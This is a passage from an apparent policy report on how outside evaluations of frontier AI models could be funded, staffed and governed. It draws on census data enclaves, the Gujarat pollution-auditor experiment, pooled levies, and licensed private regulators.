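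Approval often takes six months or more. That may be tolerable for a study of wages over 30 years, but a frontier developer can release more than one model in six months. An evaluation service would therefore have to approve people before a model was ready to test. The Bureau can also turn down a good project, because the law requires research on its confidential data to benefit the Bureau's own work. So even a public owner of data restricts outsiders to research that serves its purposes, though in this case the restriction comes from a statute.

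The centres have nonetheless produced a lot of research. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) compared economists before and after a centre opened in their city. Those who gained access published more in leading journals, and policy documents cited their work more often. Colleagues who had never used the data also benefited to some extent. The study suggests that distance and inconvenience matter even when access is open in principle, which is an argument for remote tools over supervised visits.

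Locked rooms and prison sentences protect the raw records, but published results can still give information away. In a test, the Census Bureau used only published tables from the 2010 census to reconstruct the exact location, age, sex, race and ethnicity of 46 per cent of the population. Checking tables one at a time could not have prevented this, because the information came from combining thousands of tables. Distillation poses a similar problem for anyone who checks a model's answers one by one.

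### Where the comparison breaks down

Both systems show that a state can run a service for years in which outsiders work on secrets they can't take away. They also show that ordinary measures, such as dummy data, vetting and trained staff who check results, can do much of what enclaves and proofs are meant to do. An AI equivalent could use all of these measures.

Testing AI systems differs technically from analysing medical records, though the differences are manageable. A medical analysis is a few pages of code and a table, while a test of an AI agent may involve thousands of long transcripts, which staff can't check by hand. Running a frontier model also takes scarce and expensive hardware. A stolen copy of a model's weights gives away the whole model, whereas the leak of a patient's record harms only that patient.

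A developer can also prepare a model for a test or swap it for another, whereas patients' records don't change when someone studies them. A public testing service would need some way to detect such preparation or swapping.

The difference in ownership matters most. People and businesses must answer the census by law, and the Bureau holds the results. The health service is the main customer of the companies that store doctors' records, and ministers could order data to be shared. In both cases, public authorities established a right of access before building a tool to use it. With closed models, they have built tools without first establishing that right. NDIF has working software for inspecting a large model remotely, and Inspect can put questions to almost any model, but the companies that own the weights can refuse access. The EU's power to evaluate models under its AI Act is the nearest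 equivalent to the health secretary's order, but it covers official investigations of particular models, not a standing service that researchers can apply to use.

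## Who should pay for the tools, and who should run them?

A state that secures a right of access still has to decide who pays for the tools and who runs them, and these are separate choices. British taxpayers pay for Inspect, which a public institute built, while American taxpayers pay for NDIF, which a university runs. Drug companies pay fees that support reviews of their clinical trials by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency. A state could therefore make AI developers pay for testing without letting them choose the tester, and people who distrust government laboratories can still favour government funding.

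### Where the money could come from

| Who pays | Independence from the developer | Stability | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited developer, directly | Weak, because it can hire someone else next year | Lasts while the developer wants tests or the law requires them | The developer and perhaps its customers |
| A levy on developers, paid into a pool | Strong if the pool chooses the auditor and developers don't run the pool | Good if compulsory; a voluntary pool can shrink | Developers and perhaps their customers |
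| General taxation | Strong, though politicians can redirect the work | Depends on budgets and changes of government | Taxpayers, including people the tests protect |
| Philanthropy | Strong if donors have no stake in developers | Weak, because donors are few and grants end | Donors |

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the auditor directly, which the Illinois law allows. But the developer usually picks the auditor too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another, so agencies had a reason to give generous ratings to win business. Investors then relied on ratings that didn't reflect the risk.

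The usual rules on auditor independence are hard to apply when there are so few clients. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client typically counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's yearly fees. If an auditor's only clients were five frontier developers, at least one would provide 20 per cent or more, which is above either limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

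Tax money avoids this dependence, and some governments are offering more of it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the European Commission has committed to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027 and that Canada plans to expand its safety institute. But public budgets also shrink, and Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, worry that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding and nobody else could do the work.

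Kalkar and colleagues think developers should pay because they create the risks, profit from the products and know the most about the dangers. There is also a case for making taxpayers pay, because a tax can collect a few cents from each outsider a test protects, which no toolmaker could do. But a developer that doesn't pay for testing has less reason to consider how much testing its products need, so the argument for taxation is stronger for shared tools and basic research than for routine testing of one company's model.

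Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They are particularly interested in payment by insurers or regulators, who have more reason than a developer to want an accurate answer, although an insurer has a stake in losses only up to its policy limits. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of the options, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

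### A pooled fund

The most specific voluntary plan is Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), which is modeled on the TÜV, the German system of independent safety inspection. The TÜV began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to act before they have a serious accident.

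Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or 50 cents for every $1,000. When they wrote, top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. They say this is roughly in line with what large US companies pay their financial auditors. The fund would grow as companies spent more.

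Capital spending is an awkward base for the charge, though, because a developer that rents computing from a cloud company may have little capital spending. Unless the rules counted rented computing, the charge would fall mainly on developers that own data centres.

The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, but an independent non-profit would run it. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would move to a different company after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie mention philanthropy as an extra source of funding, but in 2025 they considered it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR's $71 million in new commitments has since weakened the objection about size, at least for one organisation.

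The main objection to this plan is that it is voluntary. The companies that most need outside tests could stay away, and members could leave if they disliked the results. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose a compulsory version. A law would require companies to pay a fee in advance, based on factors such as how many kinds of model a company has and how complex they are to assess. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose a replacement.

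Existing schemes provide precedents for parts of this system.

| Scheme | Who pays | What the money pays for | Limits as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accounting oversight board | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | Oversight of auditors | Companies still hire their own auditors |
| FDA drug fees | Drug companies, by law | Official review of the companies' trials | Companies still run the trials |
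| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The firm under review | A private review that the regulator can order | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | The board's work | The trust needs top-ups from Meta |
| International Accord on textile workers' safety | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Safety programmes | Brands join voluntarily |
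| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers | Research on air pollution | It funds science rather than audits |

The accounting board and the FDA show that a government can collect such fees year after year, but neither uses them to assign private auditors to companies. Fees can also leave the industry with some influence, since Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry first.

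For access tools, the most important part of the plan is how the administrator divides the money. If a fund pays only for individual audits, evaluators have little reason to build tools their rivals will also use. Kalkar and colleagues would keep a separate account for shared methods, training and better access to information. Everyone would have access on equal terms to anything the account produced for the public benefit. If five developers each paid $20 million a year and a tenth went into this account, it would receive $10 million a year, more than the $7 million grant that the invented tool needed when developers had a common interface but no legal duty to use it.

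The Health Effects Institute may be a better precedent for this account than any of the audit schemes. It combines public and industry money, and independent committees review the projects it funds. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly let developers, evaluators and infrastructure suppliers give technical advice but not vote on who gets the money.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing how auditors are chosen and paid comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

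Auditors had to requalify every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

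- *Random assignment.* The researchers decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
- *Re-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

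Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining the new system.

Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly through cleaner waste water. The worst polluters made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was only slightly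 over.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from central payment, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment and re-checks. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get business. If the fee stayed low, assigned auditors couldn't afford to take the samples.

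Reported pollution rose sharply in the new system just when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. But all the auditors in that system became eligible at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The central pool was money raised for the study, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether a government could collect a levy from powerful companies, or stop them from trying to influence how the fund spends it.

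### From 473 factories to a handful of developers

Auditors report more truthfully when the audit system rewards them for it, and this probably applies to AI too. Koivula and Tlaie include rotation among their safeguards, but Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on it. Under its old rules, the state limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and false reports were still common.

Other parts of the system would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, enough to make random assignments hard to predict. If only two organisations can run a demanding biology test on a frontier model, the developer knows it will get one of them. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where this is expensive.

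Re-checks also pose a technical problem. A second team in Gujarat could sample the same pipe with the same equipment, but a second team testing an AI model needs access to the same version, with the same settings and safeguards. If re-checking means another supervised visit, a developer will resist it and a fund may not be able to afford it. A remote tool that stores the test and the exact version of the model would make re-checks much cheaper, which would give the fund its own reason to pay for access tools.

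AI evaluators may also be under pressure to stay on good terms with developers, even when developers don't pay them. METR takes no fees from developers, so paying it from a pool wouldn't remove its main conflict of interest, which is that it needs developers to invite it back. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research showing that access to models, legal protection and institutional legitimacy all affect who can carry out assessments that matter. The random assignment in Gujarat worked because plants had to accept the auditor they were given. An AI fund without the same legal backing could pay an evaluator but couldn't make developers give it access.

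Duflo and colleagues note that auditors may care more about their reputations in a market with few firms, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight. AI evaluators are also better known than Gujarat's auditors were, and there is no comparable evidence that they invent results. A similar reform in AI might therefore improve honesty less than the Gujarat reform, which cut false reports by 80 per cent.

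### Private auditors or public testers?

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both non-profit and for-profit, to do most of the work under public oversight. They don't want to rely on developers to assess themselves, or entirely on governments for expertise and speed. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists for subjects such as biological weapons.

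The obvious objection is capture, meaning that evaluators may come to serve the industry they are supposed to check. Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. Under their proposal, someone who had recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. These rules would help, but they don't settle who pays. Anthropic, for instance, still pays Faculty directly under their contract.

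In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) argue that the state should do more of the testing. They studied nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear security and finance. Public bodies tended to be more involved where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to check. In aviation, for example, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

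Stein and colleagues conclude from this that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could do most black-box tests and audits of governance and security, with public oversight. In the virus example, a public team might fine-tune the model and examine its activations, while a private firm checked whether the developer had followed its own safety policy.

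They acknowledge that their case studies describe who does the work in other industries, not whether those arrangements produce better audits. Access tools could also change how work is divided between public and private evaluators. One reason for public bodies to run white-box tests is that these tests expose secrets. That reason would be weaker if an enclave let a private evaluator run a probe without seeing the weights, but the possible harm to outsiders would be just as great.

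Staffing is a harder problem. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for this work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people in total were working full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. A single government might therefore need about as many people as the whole field had, and government pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for them.

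But a government can hire at least some of these people, as the UK's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff. Stein and colleagues would fund public testers from both taxes and industry fees, which could support higher pay if the law allowed it. Public bodies could also appoint private firms to do particular tests. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to put the body that oversees evaluators outside government, partly to avoid salary caps and political interference.

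Public testers can be secretive too. Brundage and colleagues find that governments rarely publish much about their tests, although the British institute publishes more than most. Some secrecy is necessary, but it makes it harder to tell whether a public tester did a good job or softened its findings to keep a developer's cooperation. A government could partly address this by publishing its methods and overall conclusions and letting a separate body see the full report.

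### Choosing one test at a time

Thurnherr and colleagues don't think one kind of organisation should do everything. They look at who should develop each test, which is a different job from running it, though the two often overlap. Using nine criteria in two steps, they first identify who is capable of developing the test, given the skills, money, model access and secret information it requires. They then choose the most suitable of those candidates by asking who could do it quickly and who is independent enough for the risk involved. Another criterion is how easily outsiders could check that the finished test works.

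Thurnherr and colleagues apply this approach to two tests for biological weapons risk. The first checks whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. The people developing this test may need classified information and close to white-box access to the model, so a public institute should develop it in-house. The second might measure how much a model helps people who use only unclassified information. Developing this test takes expertise in biology but no special access to the model, so governments could pay several outside groups to develop versions of it, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop their own.

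The criteria can conflict, and the method doesn't specify which should take priority. If a new cyber risk appeared suddenly, the developer might be able to write a test fastest but would also have the strongest interest in making it easy. Thurnherr and colleagues say their framework isn't detailed enough to settle every decision. Their criterion about checking the finished test partly addresses this problem, because a developer's conflict of interest matters less if an outsider can quickly tell when its test is bad.

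They also suggest that governments that don't want to do the testing themselves could still help by having a public body negotiate access for outside evaluators. That body would see the terms developers offer, and an evaluator that published an unwelcome finding would depend less on the developer's goodwill for its next project. Developers could still refuse access, but it would be harder for them to quietly drop an evaluator that had criticized them.

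### Licensed private regulators

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed going further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. A regulator with a good access tool could win customers by making oversight less disruptive. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers and California's SB 813 use parts of this idea.

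The main objection to private regulators is that companies would shop for the most lenient one, as banks did with credit ratings. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would oversee these regulators and could take away their licences if they failed to deliver the required results. Whether this works depends on what the government rewards and how often it notices a failure.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to compare two ways for a government to reward private regulators. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches a company behaving unsafely. A "vigilant" incentive pays the regulator routinely, but withholds the money if the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

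In the model, bounties can fail because companies adjust to the regulator they have. Suppose a thorough regulator spends $3 million on tests, while a careless one spends $1 million on tests that miss problems. A company with the thorough regulator behaves safely, so the regulator finds nothing and earns no bounty. A company with the careless regulator cuts corners, but the regulator doesn't notice, so it earns no bounty either. The careless regulator therefore loses $2 million less than the thorough one, however large the bounty is.

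Now suppose the government pays each regulator $5 million, but pays nothing if it discovers a problem the regulator missed. The thorough regulator makes $2 million. The careless one makes $4 million if the government doesn't discover the problem and loses $1 million if it does. Thoroughness is more profitable only if the government discovers more than 40 per cent of missed problems. With a fee of $10 million, that threshold falls to 20 per cent, because a careless regulator has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the higher fee in Gujarat may have worked in the same way once auditors knew that somebody might check their readings.

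Kalkar and colleagues' payment rules have some of the same features. Their fund would pay evaluators for following an approved plan, with no extra money for a favourable result or for finding more failures. An overseer would inspect a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases with credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and it could lose its licence for serious or repeated failures.

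A government that licenses private regulators still needs a way to discover the problems they miss. Accidents would reveal some of them, but waiting for accidents gives up much of the benefit of testing. The government therefore needs its own team to repeat some of the regulators' assessments. This is much less work than testing every model. If private regulators carried out 20 assessments a year and the public team repeated one in five, it would do only four. The team would still need the same depth of access as the regulators it checked.
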